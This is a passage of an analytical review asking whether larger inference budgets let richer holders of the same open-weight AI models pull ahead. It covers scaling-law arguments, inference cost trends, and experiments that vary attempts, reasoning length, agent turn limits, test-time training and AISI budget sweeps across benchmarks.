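The strongest published argument for levelling is based on diminishing returns. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) calls a model "meek" if its developer or user has a limited compute budget. It compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier developer who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both developers, better hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective each year.

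They measure performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts human text. For training compute C, they use the formula

loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute can reduce the 1.7. The rest, which the table calls avoidable loss, falls by about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. With their growth rates and 10^17 FLOP per dollar at the start, the formula gives:

| Years from the start | Frontier developer's spending advantage | Avoidable loss with $1,000 | Avoidable loss at the frontier | Gap |
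|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the difference in spending keeps growing. It shrinks because the frontier developer soon has almost no avoidable loss left to remove, while shared progress lowers the $1,000 developer's loss to the same level. On a logarithmic capability curve, the growing budget ratio would keep widening the gap. The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent, and with an older estimate of 0.057 it comes after about ten years.

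Gundlach and colleagues rely on Villalobos and Atkinson for their argument about inference. They reason that if extra inference substitutes for extra training, it should have the same diminishing returns. They use a simplified version of this tradeoff, in which halving training compute and doubling inference compute, or the reverse, leaves performance unchanged, and they omit the limits on how far the exchange can go.

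They also consider a user with a fixed inference budget per token. They assume that the cost of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, so the user can run an effectively nine times larger model each year. They also assume that training compute grows with the square of model size, so each year the user can run models with 81 times the training compute, while the frontier developer's compute grows only fivefold. Under these assumptions, the user can soon run the best model in existence.

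*Meek Models* addresses whether a person with little money will be able to run a frontier model at all, not how many tokens that person can afford. Loss is a property of the weights, so two holders of the same file have the same loss whether they use a thousand tokens or a billion on a problem. The loss gap between them is zero from the start, and any inequality between them must come from something the paper's calculation leaves out.

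Nearly equal models can also perform very differently on long tasks. Gundlach and colleagues find that when a model must get several steps right in a row, the better-funded developer keeps its advantage longer as the number of steps grows. For example, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, while one that gets 95% right completes it 8% of the time.

Their data are sparse, as they admit. On MMLU-Pro, they compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and the gap narrowed quickly. When they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. The price comparison also leaves out how many tokens each model used, and a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task if it uses many tokens.

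They name several exceptions. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data may give models skills that go beyond imitating human text, so a law about predicting text might not apply. A tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in an ability such as arithmetic, which only a small share of text involves. In contests, an opponent with more compute can look for situations that the other side handles badly, so a small advantage may decide who wins. These exceptions cover much of what people use reasoning models for, including programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds "at least for now" to the result on inference.

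### How fast the cost falls

Another argument for levelling is that hard tasks take many tokens but do not stay expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord's article on reinforcement learning, but it also bears directly on his claims about users. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, because smaller models come to match older, larger ones, models learn to reason in fewer tokens, and chips and their software become more efficient.

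The main example is FrontierMath, on which OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI also imagines a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it. At the faster rate of decline, tenfold a year, the task would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

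This seems right for a fixed task, where a holder with less money can do the same thing later. If one holder can spend $50,000 on a problem and another can spend $50, the second has to wait until the cost falls a thousandfold. That takes three years if costs fall tenfold a year, and a little over four if they fall fivefold.

But the richer holder goes on to harder tasks. After three years of tenfold annual price declines, $50,000 buys what would have cost $50 million at the start, and the poorer holder is still three years behind on the hardest problems. As the budget-ratio result implies, a price cut that applies to everyone closes the gap only where more compute no longer improves the richer holder's results. The delay matters less for work that can wait, such as a business's bookkeeping, than for urgent work, such as finding a software flaw before an attacker does.

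Much of the decline also comes from new models. The FrontierMath comparison is between two different sets of weights, and a holder who kept running the same weights would have benefited only from better hardware and software. Holders of open weights get the rest of the decline only if developers keep publishing better models. If developers stopped, costs for these holders would fall more slowly than Epoch AI's figures suggest.

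Epoch AI also cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of real capability may be falling more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score. It adds that models may have a minimum size below which they can't be good general agents. Ord had similarly said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he expected costs to fall but eventually hit a floor, perhaps while some capabilities were still too expensive for most uses.

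*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord) asks how the cost of the longest tasks AI agents can do changes as those tasks get longer each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord called his evidence for a trend weak and noisy. Epoch AI objects that he looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, which can't show how cheap their abilities became later. Both could be right, since the newest abilities could be getting more expensive at first while each older one gets cheaper. Some of the increase may also reflect the size of the tasks, since a week of human work also costs more than an hour.

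### The politics of unequal access

Shortly after OpenAI announced o3, Leicht predicted in *The Politics of Inference Scaling* that unequal access would become a political issue whether or not the actual gap was large. He argued that the most visible AI results would be very expensive, and that opponents of AI could easily tell a story about a rich elite with exclusive access to it. He also expected countries to worry more about their own computing capacity. A country without data centres can download a model but can't get much out of it if the model needs heavy inference, and it can't stockpile the results in advance. Leicht expected high costs to keep the best capabilities away from poorly funded criminals for a while, but warned against writing laws that assumed this would last.

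The political story about inequality that Leicht forecast has since appeared in much the form he described. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, warns of a country in which justice and opportunity go to those with the largest AI budgets. Wheeler (2026), in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, argues that falling prices alone won't close the gap. These articles offer little evidence about holders of identical weights, however. Frazier's evidence, for example, is mostly that people in richer areas use AI more.

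### Predictions that data could check

If Ord is right, a single open-weight model's capability should keep rising with inference spending well beyond what most holders can afford, at least on hard tasks with checkable answers. If diminishing returns instead make holders more equal, capability should level off within a modest budget. An evaluator can test these predictions by running the same weights at budgets a hundred or a thousand times apart.

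Comparing successive releases can show where the improvement comes from. If developers are training the gains from inference back into the weights, each new model should do better than the last at the same small token budget. If the gains come mostly from using more compute at deployment, new models should score about the same as old ones at small budgets and higher only at large ones.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, which implies that a holder with a constant annual budget should catch up on any fixed set of tasks. The fairest test of this would use private tasks, because developers can't tune small models to them. Ord's position is compatible with such catching up, but implies that the gap between rich and poor holders should reappear each time evaluators move to harder problems. Gundlach and colleagues' model implies that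 the gap should shrink each time, except perhaps in contests and in skills that models learn through reinforcement learning.

Ord also expects the growth in capability that comes from adding compute, including inference compute, to slow appreciably from 2027.

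## Experiments that vary the compute given to open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test how much its score depends on compute by keeping the weights fixed and measuring the score at different compute budgets. Researchers have given models more attempts at a problem, longer reasoning, more turns as agents, and further training on the test problem itself. With the extra compute, scores sometimes rose by 40 points or more and sometimes did not rise at all.

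### Many attempts at one problem

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran the first large experiments of this kind. They had open-weight models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. They stopped at 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of issues reported in real software projects, because each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing code with tools. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two closed models, resolved 43%.

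One attempt cost about 0.7 cents at the prices of the time, so 250 attempts at an issue would have cost about $1.80. Almost any holder of the weights could have paid that for an important issue. So although a budget 250 times larger greatly changed the score, it needn't have created a large gap between real holders.

The 56% depends on having a good verifier. Brown and colleagues counted an issue as resolved if any attempt passed the project's tests, but someone fixing a new bug often has no test for it yet. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests also gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code, though excluding those issues made little difference to the overall results.

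On the MATH problems, most of the benefit of extra attempts depended on recognising the right answer. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts per problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When answers were selected without the answer key, using a majority vote, a trained scoring model or both, the best improvement in the share answered correctly over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

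Extra attempts did not help every model. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% of problems to 7.1% when given 10,000 attempts, but all eight Pythia models stayed at zero. On MATH, 10,000 attempts raised the tiny Pythia-160M from 0.27% to 57%, though many of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since MATH answers are often short numbers. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers from the much stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on easier problems, and found that over 90% of it was valid.

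At equal compute, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on all three mathematics datasets, because it could make many more attempts. On CodeContests, the larger model almost always had higher coverage. Someone with a small compute budget may therefore do best with the smaller model on some tasks and the larger model on others.

Newer open-weight models are far stronger, but the pattern has held for at least one later generation. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) varied how many parallel attempts a model made at software problems and how many times it revised each one. With DeepSeek-V3, coverage was still rising at the largest budget. When a vote chose the answer, DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.8% as high as Anthropic's Claude at a fraction of the cost.

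### Spending the same budget better

Two holders with the same weights and the same compute budget can get different results if one allocates the compute more skilfully. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured how much allocation affects results. It used a closed model, Google's PaLM 2-S*, but much of the later work on open weights adopted the experiment's framing.

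Researchers sorted MATH questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them, then looked for the best use of compute at each level. On easier questions, it was often best to have the model revise its answer several times. On harder ones, independent attempts or a search in which a trained verifier scored each step worked better. Matching the method to the difficulty gave the same accuracy as choosing the best of many attempts, with about a quarter of the compute. A skilled user of open weights could therefore match a rival who has about four times the compute but uses the simpler method.

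Snell and colleagues then compared the model with one about 14 times larger, using the same total compute for both. With extra inference, the smaller model could outperform the larger one on questions it already solved some of the time. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and only a better-trained model made much difference.

The fourfold saving is somewhat optimistic, because it leaves out the compute needed to estimate how hard each question is. Snell and colleagues used 2,048 samples per question for that, more than many holders of the weights would use to answer it. They also had to train the model specially to revise and check its work, because ordinary models of the time did both badly. Reasoning models now learn to revise their work during normal training, so this part of the method is out of date.

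*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) argues that the best way to use inference compute depends on the verifier, the model that scores candidate answers, as well as on the question. A verifier trained on one model's answers often misjudges another's. Someone who downloads new weights but keeps an old verifier may therefore get less from a large compute budget than the published results suggest.

### Longer reasoning

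Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to control how long a model reasons. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 worked solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end graphics processors. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it, so that the model had to answer. To lengthen it, they replaced that marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model produced it. They called this method budget forcing.

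Lengthening the reasoning raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. The gain is two problems out of 30, so it could easily be luck. Accuracy levelled off after the sixth "Wait", and adding too many could send the model into repetitive loops. Voting over 64 answers from the original Qwen model did not match the trained model's score, which suggests that the short training run helped more than a large amount of parallel sampling.

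*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) revisits budget forcing and notes that it shortens reasoning more predictably than it lengthens it. The paper suggests varying the word inserted to prolong reasoning, or adding more randomness, to avoid loops. It also asks whether models trained by reinforcement learning would gain more from being pushed to continue.

A controlled experiment from November 2026 has largely superseded these results. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested Qwen3.5-4B, which has an eighth as many parameters as the s1 model, on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They changed only the maximum length of each answer and averaged over 16 answers per problem. They also trained a copy of the model further with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer and tested it the same way.

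| Token limit per answer | Released model | Share of its answers cut off by the limit | Copy trained with an 8,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 100% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 95% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 67% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 33% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 7% | 56.5% |

The released model gained 78.5 points from a sixteenfold increase in the token limit. Some of this gain is an artefact, because a model that runs out of tokens before writing its answer scores zero even if it has already worked out the answer. To measure this effect, Zavidnyi and colleagues cut the reasoning off at the limit and made the model answer immediately. On AIME, forcing an answer added only 8.9 points at 4,000 tokens, so most of the gain came from useful reasoning.

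On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same small change to the scaffold added 56.2 points at 4,000 tokens and required almost no extra compute. Without it, a holder with a small budget would have lost most of the score just because the model did not give an answer. An evaluator who plots a capability curve without this change will greatly overstate how unequal holders are on such questions.

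The copy trained with the 8,000-token limit scores much higher than the released model at small budgets but much lower at large ones. Its score stops rising at 16,000 tokens because it writes short answers whatever the limit. Three small model families showed the same pattern. Adding "Wait" to make a Qwen copy trained with a 4,000-token limit keep going did not improve its AIME score at the largest budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns to avoid long reasoning altogether if training gives no reward for answers that run past the limit.

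This kind of training can make holders more equal. With the released model, someone limited to 8,000 tokens per answer trails someone with 64,000 by 70 points. If the poorer holder switches to the trained copy, the gap falls to 28 points. The poorer holder doesn't have to pay for the training, since Zavidnyi and colleagues published the trained weights. But if a developer released only a version trained this way, richer holders would lose most of the benefit of longer reasoning. Holders would then be closer together, but the highest score any of them could reach would be lower.

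The trade-off was much smaller outside mathematics. At a limit of 64,000 tokens, the trained copy scored 2.2 points below the released model on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, and 1.0 point below it on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its answers were on average less than half as long as the released model's on the science test and less than a quarter as long on the programming test. All the models in the experiment were small, with four to five billion active parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

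### Effort settings and comparisons between models

Some open-weight models have settings for how much to reason. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day, at low, medium and high effort. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. Both usually scored higher with more effort, and the larger model was ahead at every level of token use.

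How much each model gained per extra token depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the larger model makes better use of tokens on harder benchmarks, while on easier ones the smaller model already does well. If so, a holder who can run only the smaller model starts with a lower score on hard tasks and also gains less from each extra token. These gains per token are rough estimates because each model had only three effort settings.

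The rest of the analysis covers many more models but isn't a controlled test. Ruiloba Portilla grouped test runs by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. In every half-year period, the averages levelled off as token use grew, and the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally rose over time. But the groups contain different models, so the averages could level off because the models that use the most tokens aren't the best ones, even if each model would improve with more tokens.

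The same problem affects Ruiloba Portilla's 25-fold exchange rate between training and inference compute. The estimate comes from comparing groups of models that also differ in age, data and training method, so it is of little use for comparing two parties that have the same model weights.

### Agents with more turns

An agent can fail because its scaffold stops it too early. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, studied this with 19 open-weight and seven closed models. In CTI-REALM, an agent reads a report about a cyberattack, searches a store of computer logs for traces of it, and writes a rule that would detect it. The benchmark allows 70 messages per task. An agent that runs out of messages scores zero on the task, including the parts it had already done correctly. Garg and colleagues ran 50 tasks at this limit and then raised the limit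 to 300 messages.

At 70 messages, the open-weight Kimi K3 led with a score of 0.69 out of 1. The best closed model, GPT-5.6-sol, was 0.01 behind, well within the margin of error. Raising the limit changed the leaders:

| Model | Weights | Score at up to 300 messages | Cost of all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | open | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 | closed | 0.71 | $28 |
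| GLM-5.3 | open | 0.70 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 0.69 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | closed | 0.68 | $9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | open | 0.63 | $1 |

GLM-5.3-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gained the most from the higher message limit, and DeepSeek-v4-flash was second, with a rise of 0.11. At the 70-message limit, DeepSeek-v4-flash had run out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks. Its gain is about what one would expect if its scores on those 12 tasks rose from zero to just under half marks. The extra messages seem to have helped mainly by letting slow models finish. Garg and colleagues did not need to test 12 of the 26 models at the highest limit, because those models had not reached a lower limit on any task.

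The scores at 300 messages may be a little too high for some models. For ten models, Garg and colleagues kept the finished tasks from an earlier run and repeated only those that had run out of messages. The repeated tasks started from the beginning, which gave the model another chance to finish in fewer messages. GLM-5.3-flash, for example, failed to finish two tasks in 250 messages, but needed only 91 and 60 when it repeated them with a limit of 500. Its score from a complete run at 300 messages was 0.70, which would put it third. The difference could also be chance, and Garg and colleagues treat the top models as tied.

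GLM-5.3-flash cost about four cents per task, so a holder with little money could reach the flat part of its curve. Across the ten best models, cost had almost no relation to score. A run of 50 tasks used between 10 and 62 million input tokens, or 0.2 to 1.2 million per task, mostly because each turn rereads the earlier ones. The research group from the earlier example, with a million tokens per problem, could do most of this work about as well as the company with a billion.

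*DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) reports a smaller test, of attack instead of defence. It gave several models budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens on ten penetration-testing scenarios, in which a model tries to break into a test system. DeepSeek v4 Flash did not achieve a full break-in in any scenario at either budget. DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse overall than GLM 5.1, but the two succeeded in different scenarios. The better of their two results in each scenario, taken together, matched Claude Opus 4.7, though this doubles the token budget. A full run cost $3.57 with DeepSeek v4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7.

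This is weak evidence about the effect of compute, because with one run per scenario, a single lucky success can look like a benefit of the larger budget. The result for the combined models is more suggestive, because two models with different weaknesses can solve more scenarios than two attempts by the same model. Users can download both models for free, so a second set of weights may provide part of the apparent benefit of a larger budget.

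### When longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. One task is to count the fruits someone has, an apple and an orange, when the prompt also contains several irrelevant statements full of numbers. The correct answer is always two. The researchers collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With five distracting statements, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest.

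This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes. A model that is distracted by the irrelevant numbers will probably write more, so the distraction may cause both the long answer and the mistake. When Gema and colleagues instead told R1 how much to reason, with budgets from zero to a few thousand tokens, its accuracy on this task barely changed.

Results on other tasks were mixed. When R1 had to predict students' grades from a list of characteristics, asking it to reason for longer made its predictions worse, but including a few worked examples in the prompt removed the effect. On logic puzzles, the three open-weight models (R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) did worse in their longer answers when they reasoned freely, but showed no clear trend when given a stated budget. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned, so Gema and colleagues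 had to build their own tests.

A holder with a large budget who notices that longer reasoning makes the answers worse can avoid the harm by stopping the model earlier. The extra money is useless on such tasks, but it needn't put the richer holder behind. The risk is greater for someone who sets effort to maximum on every task without checking the results.

### Training on the problem itself

In the experiments described so far, the weights stayed fixed while the model worked. Someone who has the weights can also change them by training the model on the problem it is trying to solve. A customer of a closed model can do this only if the developer allows it.

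In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time. In each round, the model proposes 512 solutions, a program scores them, and training adjusts a small set of added weights to make the best solutions more likely. The model starts many of its next attempts from the most promising earlier solutions. After 50 rounds and 25,600 attempts, the holder of the weights keeps the single best solution and no longer needs the trained model.

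A run cost about $500 on a service that rents hardware and software for training open models. The model averaged 16,000 tokens per attempt, which comes to about 410 million tokens. To see what the training added, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also took 25,600 independent attempts from the same model with its original weights.

| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600 independent attempts | Training on the problem |
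|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of a program on an H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 µs | 5,390 µs | 1,161 µs |
| Running time of a program on an A100 chip (lower is better) | 4,531 µs | 9,220 µs | 2,198 µs |
| Programming contest, geometry (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest, scheduling (higher is better) | 847.7 million | 772.4 million | 848.4 million |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
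| Removing noise from data on single cells (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Training on the problem beat the best human result on every problem in the table, while independent attempts did so only on the Erdős problem, an open question in number theory. But training fell just short of an earlier AI result on another mathematical inequality, and it did no better than the top human entry in a second chip-programming contest.

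Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered on the H100 problem by removing them. Independent attempts produced a program that ran in 5,352 microseconds on their own timer. Building on earlier solutions, with no change to the weights, cut this to 2,061. Training without building on earlier solutions only reduced it to 5,274, while doing both reduced it to 1,203. Most of the improvement was therefore available to anyone who could run the model repeatedly, including customers of a closed service, but no version without both beat the best human.

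At $500 a problem, a small research group can afford to use this method on a few important problems, though not on the thousands that a large company could. On those few, the group could get results that previously required stronger closed models. The method works only when a program can give each solution a score that improves gradually. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave problems with a plain right or wrong answer, and those that can't be checked automatically, to future work.

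### How steep the curves are

Returns to inference compute vary widely among the results that allow a calculation. The table treats a CTI-REALM score of 1 as 100 points and assumes that each tenfold increase in compute within the tested range added the same number of points.

| Weights and tasks | What increased | Who or what chose the answer | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
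| Qwen3.5-4B on AIME | token limit, from 4,000 to 64,000 | single answer | 65 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash on CTI-REALM | message limit, from 70 to 250 | single answer | 20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite | attempts, from 1 to 250 | the projects' tests | 17 |
| Llama-3-8B on MATH | attempts, from 100 to 10,000 | answer key | 8 |
| Kimi K3 on CTI-REALM | message limit, from 70 to 300 | single answer | 5 |
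| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | attempts, from 1 to 10,000 | the problems' tests | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B on MATH | attempts, from 100 to 10,000 | vote or scoring model | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B on AIME, after training with an 8,000-token limit | token limit, from 16,000 to 64,000 | single answer | 0 |

The steepest slope covers little more than a tenfold range. Qwen3.5-4B finishes 93% of its answers by 64,000 tokens, so raising the limit further would change little, and a holder with a thousand times that budget would have to spend it on parallel attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, the slope averaged 17 points per tenfold increase over a 250-fold range, with a verifier. If it continued to a thousandfold, it would put about 50 points between the research group and the company. That figure extrapolates from a 2024 model, and none of these experiments measures a large current open-weight model over a thousandfold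 range of budgets.

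## Budget sweeps on frontier models by the UK AI Security Institute

The open-weight models that researchers have tested across the widest ranges of inference budgets are mostly small or old. AISI has run similar tests on much stronger closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. These tests show how much a large budget helped the best models of early 2026.

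### How the June 2026 study worked

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers also used results that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

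The token budgets covered everything a model read or wrote during one attempt. They ranged from 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, to 100 million on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. No model could process that much text at once, so whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with the model's own summary of them, a technique called context compaction.

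A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at each task. In five of them, the scaffold replied only that it had saved the answer. In the other five, it reported whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the attempt after the first fully correct answer, which McFadyen and colleagues call oracle feedback. A separate language model ended an attempt early if it judged that three submissions in a row were the same answer in different words. The cybersecurity tests used only oracle feedback.

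To draw the capability curves, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first produced a correct answer. The height of the curve at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = (attempts with a correct answer within t tokens) / (all attempts).

On tasks with partial credit, an attempt's best score counts from the moment the model reaches it.

This curve can never fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. Without feedback, neither the model nor its user would know which submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and none on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the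 loss on some benchmarks.

The low end of each curve comes from the early part of long attempts, but someone with little money would run the model differently. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, points out that an agent may choose a different strategy if it knows its budget in advance. A holder with a million tokens could tell the model its limit and get a quicker, rougher approach. The curves may therefore exaggerate the disadvantage of a small budget, though METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

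### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues worked out the largest budget that published evaluations typically allow on each benchmark, then measured how much the average score rose between that budget and their own limit. The last column below shows this gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Usual budget | Budget tested | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
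|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 12 points |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

On TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, performance rises with the token budget nearly as steeply as on FrontierMath. The gain looks small only because the usual budget was already close to the limit. AISI reports that raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The research group from the earlier example, with a million tokens per problem, would therefore fall well behind on such work, even though evaluators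 who already allow 7 million or 16 million tokens would gain little by allowing more.

On HealthBench, where models give medical advice with no way to check it, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

The FrontierMath result is the least certain. A gain of 11.7 points on 12 tasks amounts to solving about 1.4 more tasks, and the spread between models was almost as large as the average gain. The problems also came from the public part of the benchmark, and McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been in newer models' training data.

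### Which curves were still rising

To apply their plateau threshold of one point per tenfold increase, McFadyen and colleagues measured each curve's slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2).

A curve counts as still rising if the score rises by at least 0.3 points during the last doubling of the budget, since log10(2) is about 0.3. This threshold is so small that two attempts that first succeed in the second half of the budget are enough to meet it on TerminalBench, which has five attempts at each of 86 tasks, and one is enough on FrontierMath.

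By this rule, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still gaining at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag exercises were still gaining at 50 million. In these exercises, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a test system. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still gaining at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off at a low score, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off at a high one.

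On other benchmarks, the models differed in how much they gained from larger token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still gaining at 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern by age or company, and McFadyen and colleagues expected some of its rising curves to flatten soon after the limit.

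Some of the plateaus may come from the rule that ended an attempt when the model kept giving nearly the same answer. Outside TerminalBench, this rule ended more than nine in ten unsuccessful attempts, long before the model had used its token budget. A holder whose scaffold pushed the model towards a new approach might have gained more from the same budget.

### Longer attempts, more attempts and feedback

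McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that could use the whole budget with ten attempts that could each use a tenth of it. A task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
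| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

On the three benchmarks where the model works with tools, splitting a small token budget ten ways leaves each attempt too short to make progress. With a million tokens, it is better to use them all on one attempt at such a task, while 50 million tokens are enough for several attempts of sufficient length.

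The large gains on the first two benchmarks should be discounted somewhat. A single attempt often stopped early because the model repeated itself, leaving much of its budget unspent, so ten attempts usually used more tokens. On HealthBench, another language model graded the answers, and for this comparison an attempt passed if its best score was above the overall median. McFadyen and colleagues found that the grader's errors were large but equally likely to be too high or too low. They argue that such errors cancel out, but they don't when one mistakenly high score in ten is enough to pass. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so the ten attempts did contain more right answers, although a user would still have to pick them out.

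On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. A richer holder of the weights therefore has a harder time using its advantage under a deadline, when much of the extra money has to go into parallel attempts.

Allowing resubmission within one attempt raised the success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points, with the smallest gain on FrontierMath and the largest on Humanity's Last Exam. Oracle feedback on whether each answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, the difference between having feedback and not having it could be chance.

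Feedback on whether an answer is correct inflates the result for Humanity's Last Exam, since someone with a new scientific question has no answer key. The gain from exceeding the usual budget was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Feedback made much less difference on FrontierMath, where the gain was about 12 points with it and 11 without. In capture-the-flag exercises, feedback is realistic because an attacker can tell whether a break-in has worked.

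### What newer models do better

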